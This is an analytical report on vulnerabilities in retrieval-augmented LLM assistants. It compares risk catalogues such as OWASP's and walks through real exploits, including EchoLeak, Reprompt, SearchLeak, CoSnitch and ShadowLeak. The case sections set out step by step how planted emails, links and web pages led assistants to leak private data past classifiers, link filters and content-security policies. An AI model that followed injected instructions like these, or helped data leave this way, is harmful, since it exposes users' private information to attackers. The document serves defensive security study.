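# Unknown vulnerabilities in retrieval-augmented LLM applications: what risk catalogues miss, what patches leave open, and how the gaps are found

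## How a retrieval-augmented application works, and what an unknown flaw in it is

A retrieval-augmented application uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which lets a large language model answer from documents that were not in its training data. The application searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and copies the best ones into the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model then writes its answer from this prompt. A team at Facebook AI Research introduced the method in 2020 (Mu, Hu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). It was meant to reduce invented answers and make up for outdated knowledge. Many companies now run assistants of this type on their mail and shared files.

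Drawing on stored documents makes the application useful, but it also creates the security problem. The documents have many authors, and anyone whose text gets into the store can affect an answer without changing the model or the user's question.

### One request, step by step

In an invented example, a purchasing officer at a manufacturing company asks the company's assistant what price the firm agreed with its pump supplier. The assistant works as Microsoft's documentation describes Microsoft 365 Copilot. It also fits the six-stage pipeline in *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026): outside sources, indexing, retrieval, prompt assembly, generation and response.

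Before anyone asks a question, an indexing program goes through mailboxes and shared folders, extracts the text of each item and cuts it into passages, or chunks. Microsoft's page on semantic indexing lists mailboxes, Word and PowerPoint files, PDFs and web pages among the supported material, plus whatever an organisation imports from outside systems. The indexed text can therefore come from any employee, any partner who can edit a shared folder and, through mail, anyone who knows an employee's address. The builders of the later steps assume that the extracted text matches what a person would see on opening the file, and that each chunk makes sense on its own. Mu and colleagues explain that chunk size is a compromise, since long chunks blur the main point and short ones break up the meaning. A badly placed cut can leave a price in one chunk and its expiry date in another.

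An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The vector only represents what the chunk is about, so later steps have no record of who wrote it unless the builders store the author's name with the vector.

The same embedding model converts the officer's question into a vector *q*, and the retriever compares *q* with the stored vectors. A common measure is the cosine similarity between *q* and a stored vector *d*, (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖), which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. The retriever shortlists close matches, and a re-ranking model picks the final few. The officer writes the query, but the people who wrote the stored passages also influence the ranking, because their wording determines how close a passage is to a likely question. The builders assume that a close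 match is also relevant and current.

Search includes a permission check. According to Microsoft's description of its architecture, Copilot retrieves only what the signed-in user may already read. The check does not restrict who wrote the text, so a stranger's email in the officer's inbox passes because the officer is allowed to read it.

Next, the application assembles the prompt from the developers' standing instructions (the system prompt), the officer's question and the chosen passages. Copilot can also draw on chats, meetings, the web and attached files, according to Microsoft's support pages. The system prompt typically sets out the assistant's role, policies and tools, and in documented cases it has held passwords for other systems, according to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026). The prompt now contains both the most trusted and the least trusted text in the application,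 and the developers rely on the model to distinguish between them.

The model generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Anyone whose text is in the prompt can influence the answer. The builders assume that the model will use the supplier's email as evidence about prices and will not follow any instructions in it.

Copilot runs further lookups and checks for security, compliance and privacy before it displays an answer in the chat window, according to Microsoft's guide to the product. A chat window works much like a small web browser, in that it shows links and may fetch images from other servers. Its programmers assume that the assistant wrote the answer, although some of the wording may come from the supplier or someone posing as the supplier.

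Some assistants can also act, for instance by sending mail or running a command. The model writes the request (a tool call), and the application carries it out, often with the officer's own permissions, because it is designed on the assumption that the officer wanted it. Whatever the tool returns is added to the prompt, which then includes text from another outside author. Microsoft (2025) points out that a fraudulent message sent out of the company this way passes the usual checks for forged senders, because it does come from the employee's account.

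### Instructions and documents in one stream

A similar weakness once let text that a visitor typed into a web form run as a database command. Developers largely solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no such mechanism. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a model does not separate data from instructions and only predicts the next token.

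A conventional model has one embedding per token, so the word "approve" starts out as the same numbers whether it appears in the system prompt or in a supplier's email (*ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025). The model has to infer from context where the word came from. Developers label the parts of a prompt, and model makers train their models to rank system instructions above retrieved text, but nothing in the architecture guarantees that ranking.

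Models mix up sources even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) built 300 tasks in which a user pastes a text, asks for an edit and types a casual remark on the line below. All 20 models tested sometimes included the remark in the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Adding a blank line before the remark did not significantly reduce the rate for any model. Explicit markers around the pasted text reduced the rate for 19 of the 20 but did not eliminate the errors. The rate fell from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The remarks asked for nothing, so these figures measure confusion about sources, not how often attacks succeed.

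An attacker can exploit the same confusion through indirect prompt injection, planting text in material the model will read so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) gave an early account of the technique and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant. Unlike in direct prompt injection, where the user is the attacker, the user here is the victim and the attacker never interacts with the assistant. In the purchasing example, an email that looks like the supplier's contains a passage aimed at the model, and the officer receives an answer with the wrong bank account in it.

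Microsoft does not treat every such influence as a vulnerability, since all text in a prompt is there to influence the output. It uses the word only for cases with a security impact, such as an unintended action or the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it (exfiltration). People disagree about whether the underlying confusion can ever be fully fixed, and David C doubts that it can.

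### Three degrees of unknown

In ordinary software security, a zero-day is a flaw that someone can already exploit but that the people responsible for the system do not know about or have not yet fixed. The name refers to the number of days they have had to fix it. A zero-day can still be a well-known type of flaw. For example, many zero-days in web browsers are kinds of memory error that textbooks have covered for decades.

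For a retrieval-augmented application, it also matters whether anyone has described that kind of flaw before. Builders work from catalogues, which are published lists of risks or attacks. A well-known one is the Top 10 for LLM applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Most catalogue entries are classes, which are kinds of weakness with one underlying cause. An attacker uses an instance, which is one concrete way of exploiting a class in one product.

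The least unknown kind of flaw is a new instance of a class that risk catalogues already list. Suppose the company's testers planted instructions in the bodies of emails, saw the assistant ignore them, and stopped there. Later an attacker plants instructions in the speaker notes of a shared slide deck, which the indexing program also extracts, and the model follows them. The builders knew to test for prompt injection, which is first on OWASP's list, but they had a blind spot, a region of inputs that their tests did not reach.

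Listed weaknesses can also combine in ways that no list describes. Suppose the testers know that planted text can steer an answer, but rate the danger low because the assistant has no tool for sending anything outside the company. The web team knows that the chat window fetches pictures from other servers, but also rates the danger low because only the assistant writes to the window. Each judgement is reasonable by itself. Together, though, the two weaknesses mean that a stranger's email can produce an answer that leaks private data as soon as it appears on screen. EchoLeak, a real flaw in Copilot that Reddy and Gujral (2025) analyse, combined weaknesses in this way.

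Some classes of flaw are not in any catalogue. Nobody can give a current example, because writing it down would create an entry, so the closest substitute is a class that has only just been described. The one in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) may qualify. A spreadsheet cell can store 1,000,000 with a display format that divides by a thousand, so a person sees $1,000 while common extraction programs output 1,000,000. If the pump supplier's quotation were built like this, the officer's manager would approve one figure and the assistant would report another. Li examined ten extraction programs and found 31 places in Office files where the output of at least one differed from what a person sees. Of these, 19 exposed text that a person cannot see, and 12 dropped text that a person can. In tests, the number-format trick misled each of four chat assistants in at least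 nine of ten trials. A detector that looks for planted instructions or hidden text would miss the trick, because it uses neither.

It is debatable how new this is. The survey by Xu and colleagues already lists an attack that hides text in common file formats so that extraction copies it into the store, so the part that exploits display rules looks more like a new class than the part that exploits hidden text. The tests used files given directly to an assistant or coding agent, though Li notes that a document in a shared index could also affect other people's answers.

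Some failures can happen without an attacker. Suppose one document lists the cost centres that the company will close, and a staff directory shows who works in each. The officer is allowed to read both, and neither says who will lose their job. When the officer asks about the reorganisation, the assistant combines the two and lists those people. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, calls this aggregation inference and argues that it would persist even if prompt injection were completely solved.

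Age alone can also make a genuine document harmful. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed. An outdated document overturned 30% of the answers that a Llama model had given correctly without it, and 37% for a Qwen model, even when the prompt did not tell the model to trust the document. Last year's price list could mislead the purchasing officer in the same way. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports that even retrieval from a store with nothing directly harmful in it can lead a model to give dangerous information from its own training that it would ordinarily withhold. Random documents led to the safest answers, which suggests that a longer prompt alone does not cause the effect.

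A builder whose only list covers attacks will not find these flaws on it, but database specialists have worried about aggregation for decades. It therefore makes sense to define "unknown" relative to the builder. An unknown, or uncatalogued, flaw is a way for the application to fail that no catalogue its builders used describes, either because the class is new or because known weaknesses combine in a new way. The slide deck with planted speaker notes does not qualify, even though it surprised the testers.

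### What counts as a patch

A patch is any change made to close a reported flaw. In ordinary software, this is usually a change to the code. A developer finds the faulty lines, rewrites them and reruns the input that caused the failure. If the program now handles that input correctly, it will normally keep doing so.

An assistant can be patched in more places: the program code, a filter, the system prompt, the permissions, or the model's training. Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, from probabilistic ones, which only make it less likely to succeed. Changes to code and permissions can be deterministic. For example, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an attacker could extract data through images in an assistant's answers. Microsoft blocked that route completely, then closed related ones, such as certain untrusted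 links. The purchasing company could also bar its assistant from files with a confidentiality label. Such patches are about as dependable as those for ordinary software, but they only limit the damage, because the model remains as easy to mislead as before.

The other patches try to change how the model handles the text, or to block the text before it reaches the model. A guardrail is a filter or classifier that inspects what enters or leaves the model and blocks what it flags as harmful. Microsoft trained its guardrail, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques and must update it continually as new ones appear. Developers can also patch the prompt by marking outside text with special characters and telling the model to ignore any instructions in that text.

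A deeper change is to retrain the model. Zverev and colleagues rotated the embedding of every token that arrives as data, so that the same word has different numbers in a document and in an instruction, and then fine-tuned the model. On one benchmark of instructions planted in text, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) fell from 14.7% to 4.9% across several small open models, so about one attempt in twenty still worked. A company that rents its model from a vendor could not make this change on its own.

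Failures without an attacker need different repairs, since a filter for malicious text will not stop an old price list. Ahmed and colleagues found that giving models the relevant dates changed little, but stating explicitly when a document stopped applying led the larger Qwen model to switch to the current answer in all 50 test cases. That fix works only if somebody knows the expiry date and records it. The list of people about to lose their jobs is even harder to prevent, because each document passes its permission check. Tallam sees no established equivalent of the parameterised query for deciding whether the combination is allowed.

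A bug report usually describes one instance of a flaw, and the builders have to work out how much of the class their patch has closed. To study that problem, and the problem of classes missing from every catalogue, some researchers compare catalogues or follow case reports and vulnerability records past the first fix. Others run controlled experiments, prove mathematical limits, or attack systems with permission, which is known as red-teaming. Researchers also estimate statistically what testing has yet to find and monitor assistants in daily use.

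## What the published risk catalogues list and what they leave out

Whether a flaw counts as uncatalogued depends on which catalogues the builders used. The main ones have different authors and sort risks by different criteria. The purchasing company's developers would probably start with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, because it is free, short and written for people who build software.

### How the lists are made

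OWASP released the first edition of its catalogue of LLM application risks in 2023. For the third edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to August 3, 2026, hundreds of security experts voted on which risks matter most. Prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs.

One of the ten headings, "vector and embedding weaknesses", deals mainly with retrieval. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* traces it to the 2025 edition, which came out on November 17, 2024, according to TrustThink's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (2025). The entry covers flaws in how an application generates, stores or retrieves vectors, which can let an attacker plant search results. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* explains that when several customers share one database,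 an attacker may also be able to infer the contents of another customer's documents even though the login system works.

The entry appeared four years after RAG did, but soon after research on attacking RAG began. For *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026) searched the titles of computer science preprints from January 2020 onwards. Every security-relevant result dated from 2024 or later.

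The 2026 edition kept all ten categories and reordered eight. OWASP also checked the experts' vote against recorded incidents for the first time. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the document at length, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

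Expert rankings and incident counts differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Experts put prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would not have made the list. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because a low count could also mean that attacks are rare or go unreported. Some cases may also be recorded under other names, since the standard weakness codes do not capture the model's role in a flaw. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh because it ranked near the top on incidents, although experts placed it near the bottom.

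MITRE, a US non-profit, organises its ATLAS knowledge base by attackers' tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data, and lists the techniques that serve each one. The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Both cover machine learning in general. Nouyep and colleagues point out that ATLAS does not model the stages of a retrieval pipeline or show which techniques apply to a particular deployment. The purchasing company's developers would have to work that out themselves.

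Two schemes from 2026 deal only with retrieval. One, SLOT, by Xu and colleagues, is named after its four axes: the surface where the attacker acts, the layer of defence at that point, the security objective that the attack breaks, and the attacker's target. The target axis separates attacks meant to change the answer to one known question from attacks meant to shift the answers to many questions not yet asked. For example, a dishonest pump supplier might want the assistant to give the wrong price for one contract, or to recommend the supplier's pumps whenever anyone in the company asks about pumps. The second aim is harder to achieve and harder to notice.

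Nouyep and colleagues built their scheme as a causal chain. A type of system exposes surfaces, which enable attacks. Each attack exploits a weakness and creates a risk to confidentiality, integrity or availability. From 43 publications, they identified 38 attacks, 12 weaknesses, 41 risks and 72 mitigations. A developer enters six properties of an application, such as whether outsiders can add documents and whether it remembers past conversations, and gets a list of the risks that apply.

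### Gaps that researchers have measured

The broadest comparison is the MIT AI Risk Repository (Slattery et al., 2024), which sorted the risks in 43 published frameworks into 23 subdomains. The average framework mentioned 34% of the subdomains, or about eight, and the most thorough one missed roughly 30%. These figures are a reason to consult more than one list, but they overstate the problem for a retrieval-augmented application. Some subdomains, such as environmental harm, are unrelated to the security of retrieved documents, and many frameworks are narrow on purpose.

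Nouyep and colleagues compared their own catalogue with OWASP's 2025 edition and judged that theirs covered seven of OWASP's ten entries fully and two partly. The remaining entry, runaway use of computing resources, was outside their scope. This was a self-assessment, and a single person had extracted the attacks and risks from the literature.

The retrieval schemes also show where research has been thin. Mu and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on RAG security and found that data poisoning, the planting of false or malicious material in the store, made up 28.4% of the literature, far more than any other topic. In the meta-model, 16 of the 38 attacks are poisoning attacks and only two aim to degrade the service. Five of the model's 41 risks have no documented mitigation, including advertising that an outsider slips into the answers and conflicts between retrieved passages. These proportions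 reflect what researchers publish, which may differ a good deal from what attackers do.

Xu and colleagues placed 14 benchmarks on SLOT's axes and found that every one tested attacks on specific known questions. None covered a supplier who wants favourable answers whatever the question, or an attacker who works at several points of the pipeline at once. A ranked list could not have shown these gaps, because it has no place for a combination that nobody has tested. SLOT can only show gaps along its chosen axes, however. It requires every threat to have an adversary, so it leaves out errors caused by outdated documents, such as last year's price list.

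All of these comparisons measure one catalogue against another, or against several combined, so a risk that none of them lists cannot lower any score. The meta-model's stopping rule has the same limit. Its structure reportedly stopped changing after the first 35 publications, and the last eight added no new types. These types are general ones such as "attack" and "risk", so a completely new attack would fit the existing type and leave the structure unchanged. The structure's stability therefore doesn't show that few attacks remain to be found. Nouyep and colleagues accept that their catalogue is complete only for documented threats, and they keep one numbered entry, R0, to mark what lies outside it.

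### Why entries are missing

Most catalogues add an entry only when there is evidence for it, usually a past incident or a published attack. The meta-model formally requires at least one publication documenting the way in before an attack can be linked to a surface. OWASP's list shows the resulting delay. EchoLeak became public in June 2025, and the 2026 edition explicitly names the route it used to leak data, chat windows that automatically fetch outside material. An expert vote can get ahead of the documented evidence, and may have done so for prompt injection, but the experts lagged behind the evidence on misinformation.

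The lists also describe weaknesses one at a time, while attackers combine them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) gives the example of a poisoned document whose disguised instructions expose the system prompt and then trigger a tool with too many permissions. This single attack belongs under at least three headings. Nouyep and colleagues say that leaving out such combinations is a limitation of their catalogue.

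After the EchoLeak flaw became public, for example, Reddy and Gujral matched each step of the attack to existing catalogue entries. The table below gives their matches for two OWASP lists. In the web list, server-side request forgery means getting a trusted server to fetch an address on the attacker's behalf.

| What went wrong | OWASP list for LLM applications (2023) | OWASP list for web applications (2021) |
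|---|---|---|
| The input filter missed instructions hidden in an email | Prompt injection | Injection |
| Retrieval put an outsider's email next to internal material | Excessive agency | Broken access control; insecure design |
| The output filter left an outside link in the answer | Insecure output handling | Injection; insecure design |
| The answer included an image from an outside address | Sensitive information disclosure | Server-side request forgery, or none |
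| A trusted Microsoft service fetched the outside address | Insecure output handling; sensitive information disclosure | Server-side request forgery; insecure design |
| The answer did not mention the email | Overreliance, insecure output handling, or both | Logging and monitoring failures |

Every step fits somewhere in the two lists, and the six steps use five of the ten LLM headings. No step was new, but Reddy and Gujral worked backwards from a published attack, so their table cannot show that a developer with both lists would have predicted the chain. Ten headings make 45 possible pairs and 252 possible sets of five. Most of those sets are meaningless, and neither list indicates which ones are dangerous. Even though Reddy and Gujral already knew the attack, they recorded two of the matches as "or none" and "or both".

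Ranking makes this worse. Output handling appears in three of the six rows, yet it has dropped to tenth place in the 2026 edition. A team working down the list would reach it last, because each risk is ranked on its own and not by how it enables the others. ATLAS does better because its case studies show the steps of an attack in sequence, but they too record attacks that someone has already carried out or demonstrated.

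General lists also miss harms that matter only in one trade. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann and colleagues at Bloomberg (2025) drew up a taxonomy of risky content for finance and compared it with existing ones. They then ran open-source guardrails on material from red-teaming exercises, and the guardrails missed most of the risks in the taxonomy. Their makers had built them to catch things like hate speech and violence, and a sentence that favours one investment over another contains neither, so the result doesn't show that the guardrails were bad at their intended job. Similarly, if the purchasing company's assistant mentions one bidder's sealed price before the deadline, the company may have to cancel the tender, but a general filter would detect only a number and a company name.

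General work includes some specialised material, but only when someone knows the field well enough to write the entry. SC Media describes a scenario from OWASP's vector and embedding entry in which a financial advice bot became colder towards people worried about debt after retrieval was added. Xu and colleagues list a benchmark that measures injection by its clinical consequences.

Finally, a new feature can open a route for attack that did not exist when the builders last checked the list. By the meta-model's rough count, an assistant that also handles images or other media has four more risks than one that searches only text. Searching a knowledge graph, a store of linked facts, adds one risk, which is among the five with no documented mitigation. Letting the assistant take actions adds an entire attack surface, but the catalogue contains no attacks specific to it because the 43 publications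 described none. Their absence from the catalogue does not show that such assistants are safe. OWASP published a separate list for applications that act on their own in December 2025, so a company needs a second catalogue as soon as it lets its assistant send mail.

### What the lists are good for

Catalogues are still useful because they give flaws shared names. Without those names, a tester, a developer and a lawyer can discuss the same flaw and not realise it. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's and the EU AI Act. A company that has tested for a flaw under one name can use the crosswalk to find the legal or contractual requirement that the test helps to meet.

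Shared names also help buyers. The pump company probably did not build its assistant, and its purchasing department cannot inspect a vendor's code, but it can ask every vendor for test results under the same ten headings and compare the replies. Some of this language may also reach formal standards. OWASP credits its *AI Exchange* guide with shaping the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act.

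A risk list gives developers a minimum set of checks. A team that has never considered whether two customers' documents could mix in one database will consider it after reading the vector and embedding entry. Known flaws are the easiest for an attacker to try, so a product that fails these checks is vulnerable however well it handles other risks.

Some of the advice also helps against unlisted flaws. OWASP recommends that builders assume the model will eventually be fooled, and limit what it can do and where its output can go. An assistant without permission to change bank details cannot change them, whether the attacker uses a known trick or a new one. I think this advice is more useful than the ranking itself.

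### Whether broad headings already cover everything

OWASP's headings are so wide that almost any failure fits under one of them. Instructions in speaker notes are prompt injection. The spreadsheet with the misleading number format and last year's price list both lead to misinformation. The assistant that works out who will lose their job discloses sensitive information. If a flaw is uncatalogued only when no heading fits it, there are hardly any uncatalogued flaws.

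A heading is useful to a builder, though, only if it leads to a test, with an input to try and a result that would count as failure. Some entries easily lead to one. For the shared database, a tester can store a document as one customer and check whether a search as another customer returns it. The misinformation entry also works reasonably well for the old price list, because OWASP recommends grounding answers in authoritative and current sources, and a tester can check for that by planting an outdated document.

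The same recommendation fails on the spreadsheet. The supplier's quotation is authoritative and current, and the assistant reports the stored number faithfully, so the answer would pass a grounding test despite being wrong by a factor of a thousand. To catch the error, the tester has to know that extraction programs can read a different number from the one on the screen, and would not learn that from the word "misinformation". The redundancy list is a similar case. OWASP defines disclosure in terms of an unauthorised channel, but the officer was allowed to read both documents, so every permission test passes.

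Hashemi Natanzi and Tang object to broad terms for a related reason. "Poisoning" can refer to training data, a document store, a tool description or the assistant's memory, and each needs a different defence. The standard weakness codes are even broader. Of the meta-model's 16 poisoning attacks, 14 map to the same code and no other, so a developer who has tested for only one of the 14 could truthfully report having tested for that code.

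More specific entries would help. The new wording on chat windows that fetch outside material, for example, gives a tester something to try, which the old heading did not. But specific entries make long lists. When Nouyep and colleagues ran their filter on an invented online shop with image search, open document sources and a cloud-hosted model, it removed one risk and left 40.

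## Flaws reported in deployed assistants, and what happened after the fixes

Case reports show which listed risks have led to working attacks on real products. Most come from security companies and independent researchers who attack an assistant, tell its maker, and publish after the maker has fixed the flaw. Researchers often attack the same product again, so their reports are also the best public evidence of what a patch leaves open.

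### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research department of a security company that has since joined Cato Networks, found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and reported it privately. Reddy and Gujral date Microsoft's first repairs to April and the complete fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On June 11 it published a record of the flaw under CVE-2025-32711, an identifier for publicly recorded vulnerabilities. Microsoft also said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

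In the purchasing example, the officer would not need to open the stranger's email. When the officer later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the planted instructions would make it include an image's web address in its answer, with private data written into the address. The chat window would then send the data to the attacker's server when it requested the image. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim only has to use the product normally.

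The attack had to get past the retriever and four safeguards, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim Labs' account of how it did so. The retriever was an obstacle because the attacker could not know what the officer would ask. Builders who rank passages by similarity assume that a passage close to the question will help to answer it. Aim Labs wrote one long email covering many office topics, so that many different questions would each be close to some chunk of it.

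The email next had to get past Microsoft's injection classifier, whose makers assumed that instructions meant for a model look different from instructions meant for a person. Aim Labs worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an assistant, and the classifier let it through. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples, since an injection can take on any topic, tone or language. More examples might not have been enough, though, because many office emails ask the recipient to look something up and pass it on. A classifier strict enough to stop this email might also have stopped a lot of ordinary mail.

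Copilot also had a filter that removed links to outside websites from its answers. The filter looked for the most common way of writing a link in Markdown, the plain-text notation that models use for formatting. It missed links written in other ways that Markdown allows, and the chat window displayed these as working links and images. The programmers had assumed that the filter would recognize every link the window could display.

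A content-security policy then let the browser load images only from approved domains. This blocked the attacker's own server, but a Teams service on an approved Microsoft domain fetched any outside address it received. Microsoft's developers had assumed that a request to an approved Microsoft domain would go no further. Aim Labs had first found a similar route through SharePoint that required the victim to accept an invitation. It kept searching until it found one that required no action from the victim.

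Copilot normally names the documents it used for an answer, which could have alerted the officer. But the model writes these references, so the email could include an instruction to leave them out.

Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first case of a new technique, the "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The attack fits three OWASP headings, but Ravia considers them too broad to guide a defence. Similarly, naming stack overflows separately from other buffer overflows helped programmers develop a specific protection against them.

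Willison (2025), in a blog entry also called *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, saw less novelty in the attack than Aim Labs did, calling it an "extended variant" of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim Labs sells guardrails against scope violations, so it had a reason to stress what was new. The history of data leaks through images supports Willison. Johann Rehberger recalls reporting such leaks to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat in May 2023 with a content-security policy, the same type of safeguard that EchoLeak bypassed two years later.

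### Later flaws in Microsoft's assistants

Microsoft offers several assistants under the name Copilot. EchoLeak and a later flaw, SearchLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies use. Two other flaws, Reprompt and CoSnitch, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant. If a weakness turns up in one product after Microsoft has fixed it in the other, the patch may still have worked there.

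Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) explains that a link to Microsoft's Copilot could carry a ready-written prompt, which Copilot ran as if the user had typed it. The developers assumed that the prompt expressed what the user wanted, so one click on a genuine Microsoft link gave a stranger control of the assistant. Varonis, a security company, reported the flaw to Microsoft on August 31, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on January 13, 2026, according to Red Hot Cyber. iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* also places the fix in that month's regular update and confirms that the flaw concerned the consumer version.

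A safeguard blocked Copilot from sending private data to an outside server, but it checked only the first request, so a repeat of the same request went through. The attacker's server then sent further instructions, even after the victim had closed the chat. The attacker's text first reached Copilot through a link, rather than through the retriever as in EchoLeak, but both attacks sent private data out by writing it into a web address.

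Varonis wrote in January that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot customers. Its *SearchLeak* (June 15, 2026) reported that the same way in worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot's search page, which surprised the researchers. They needed two more weaknesses to get data out. Copilot made any web code in an answer harmless, but only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the attacker's image before the filter ran. The request went to Bing's image search, which was on the list of approved domains and fetched outside addresses on request. Microsoft's developers had trusted the Teams service in the same way in EchoLeak, a flaw the company had fixed a year earlier.

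Varonis says the two web weaknesses are types security specialists have known about for years, and that the leak required all three weaknesses. As with EchoLeak, the combination was newer than most of the weaknesses in it.

Rehberger found another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that resembles EchoLeak more closely, because it began with a planted document. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a preview pane, noticed in autumn 2025, that displayed web pages inside the chat. The pane's filter removed images, but web pages also load fonts and backgrounds from other servers, and the list of approved domains was more permissive for fonts. In a demonstration, when a user opened a shared Word document and typed a greeting, Copilot searched the mailbox and leaked an email. Rehberger also noticed that the approved domains differed between Microsoft applications, so an answer that was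 safe in one could leak data in another.

CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer Copilot assistant, was new mainly in how Varonis found it. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the researchers asked Copilot how a link could run a prompt without the user's consent. Copilot refused, but its explanation of why this was impossible included an undocumented setting and the protections that supposedly disabled it. The researchers tried the setting and it worked. Their test is stronger evidence than Copilot's description, because a model can easily make up details about its own software.

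CoSnitch used a one-click link, as Reprompt had. In Varonis' account of Reprompt, the link alone ran the prompt. By the time of CoSnitch, an ordinary link only filled in the text box, but an undocumented setting made the prompt run automatically again. Microsoft may have changed the link's behavior as part of a fix, but neither company says so.

CoSnitch also let a prepared web page add instructions to the assistant's memory when a victim asked for a summary of the page, and those instructions stayed active in all later chats. Rehberger had already shown that an uploaded file could alter the consumer Copilot's memory, and Microsoft reported that flaw fixed on December 6, 2025. Varonis reported CoSnitch that same month, so the fix for files may not have covered web pages.

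Microsoft took about eight months to release the CoSnitch patch. It credits three people, including one of its own employees, with finding the flaw, but does not say whether they worked independently. If they did, others could also have found it during those eight months. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* notes that Microsoft has not explained its fix, so outsiders cannot judge how much of this class of flaw the patch covers.

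| Flaw | Product | What the victim did | Reported | Fixed | Microsoft's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked an ordinary question | January 2025 | May 2025 | 9.3 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Clicked a link | August 31, 2025 | January 13, 2026 | – |
| Rehberger's document flaw | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Used Copilot on a shared file | October 16, 2025 | March 5, 2026 | 5.3 |
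| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Clicked a link | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 | 8.8 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Clicked a link | – | By June 4, 2026 | 6.5 |

The scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Different websites list different scores for the same flaw, usually because the scorers answered one of the system's questions differently. For EchoLeak, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists Microsoft's score of 9.3, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists the US National Vulnerability Database's score of 7.5. Microsoft's score is higher because it includes harm to systems other than Copilot.

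Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives SearchLeak a severity score of 6.5. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) gives 7.5 and attributes that score to Microsoft. The correct score is 6.5, because SearchLeak needs the victim to click, and the formula yields 7.5 for an otherwise identical flaw that needs no action from the victim. Microsoft also labels SearchLeak "Critical" under a separate rating system of its own, so a news story can accurately call the flaw critical while a database calls it medium based on the 6.5. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) gives Rehberger's flaw a lower score than SearchLeak's, partly because Microsoft judged the attack hard to carry out.

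### Two patches to ChatGPT

OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT are easier to follow because the researchers who broke the first patch described what it did. The security company Radware reported a flaw called ShadowLeak to OpenAI on June 18, 2025. It affected Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT spends up to half an hour searching the web and, with the user's permission, connected accounts such as Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how a planted email led the assistant to send personal data from the mailbox to an outside server by including it in a web address.

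EchoLeak had relied on the victim's browser to request an image. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a content-security policy in the browser had no effect, and the victim's employer could not see the data leave.

The safeguards stopped some attempts. Deep Research refused to send the data when asked directly and when Radware disguised the request as the user's own. Radware eventually got around a restriction on personal data in web addresses by having the model encode the data first. The developers had apparently assumed that private data would still be readable when it reached that check. Radware reports that the final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests, but does not say how many it ran. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged it on September 3.

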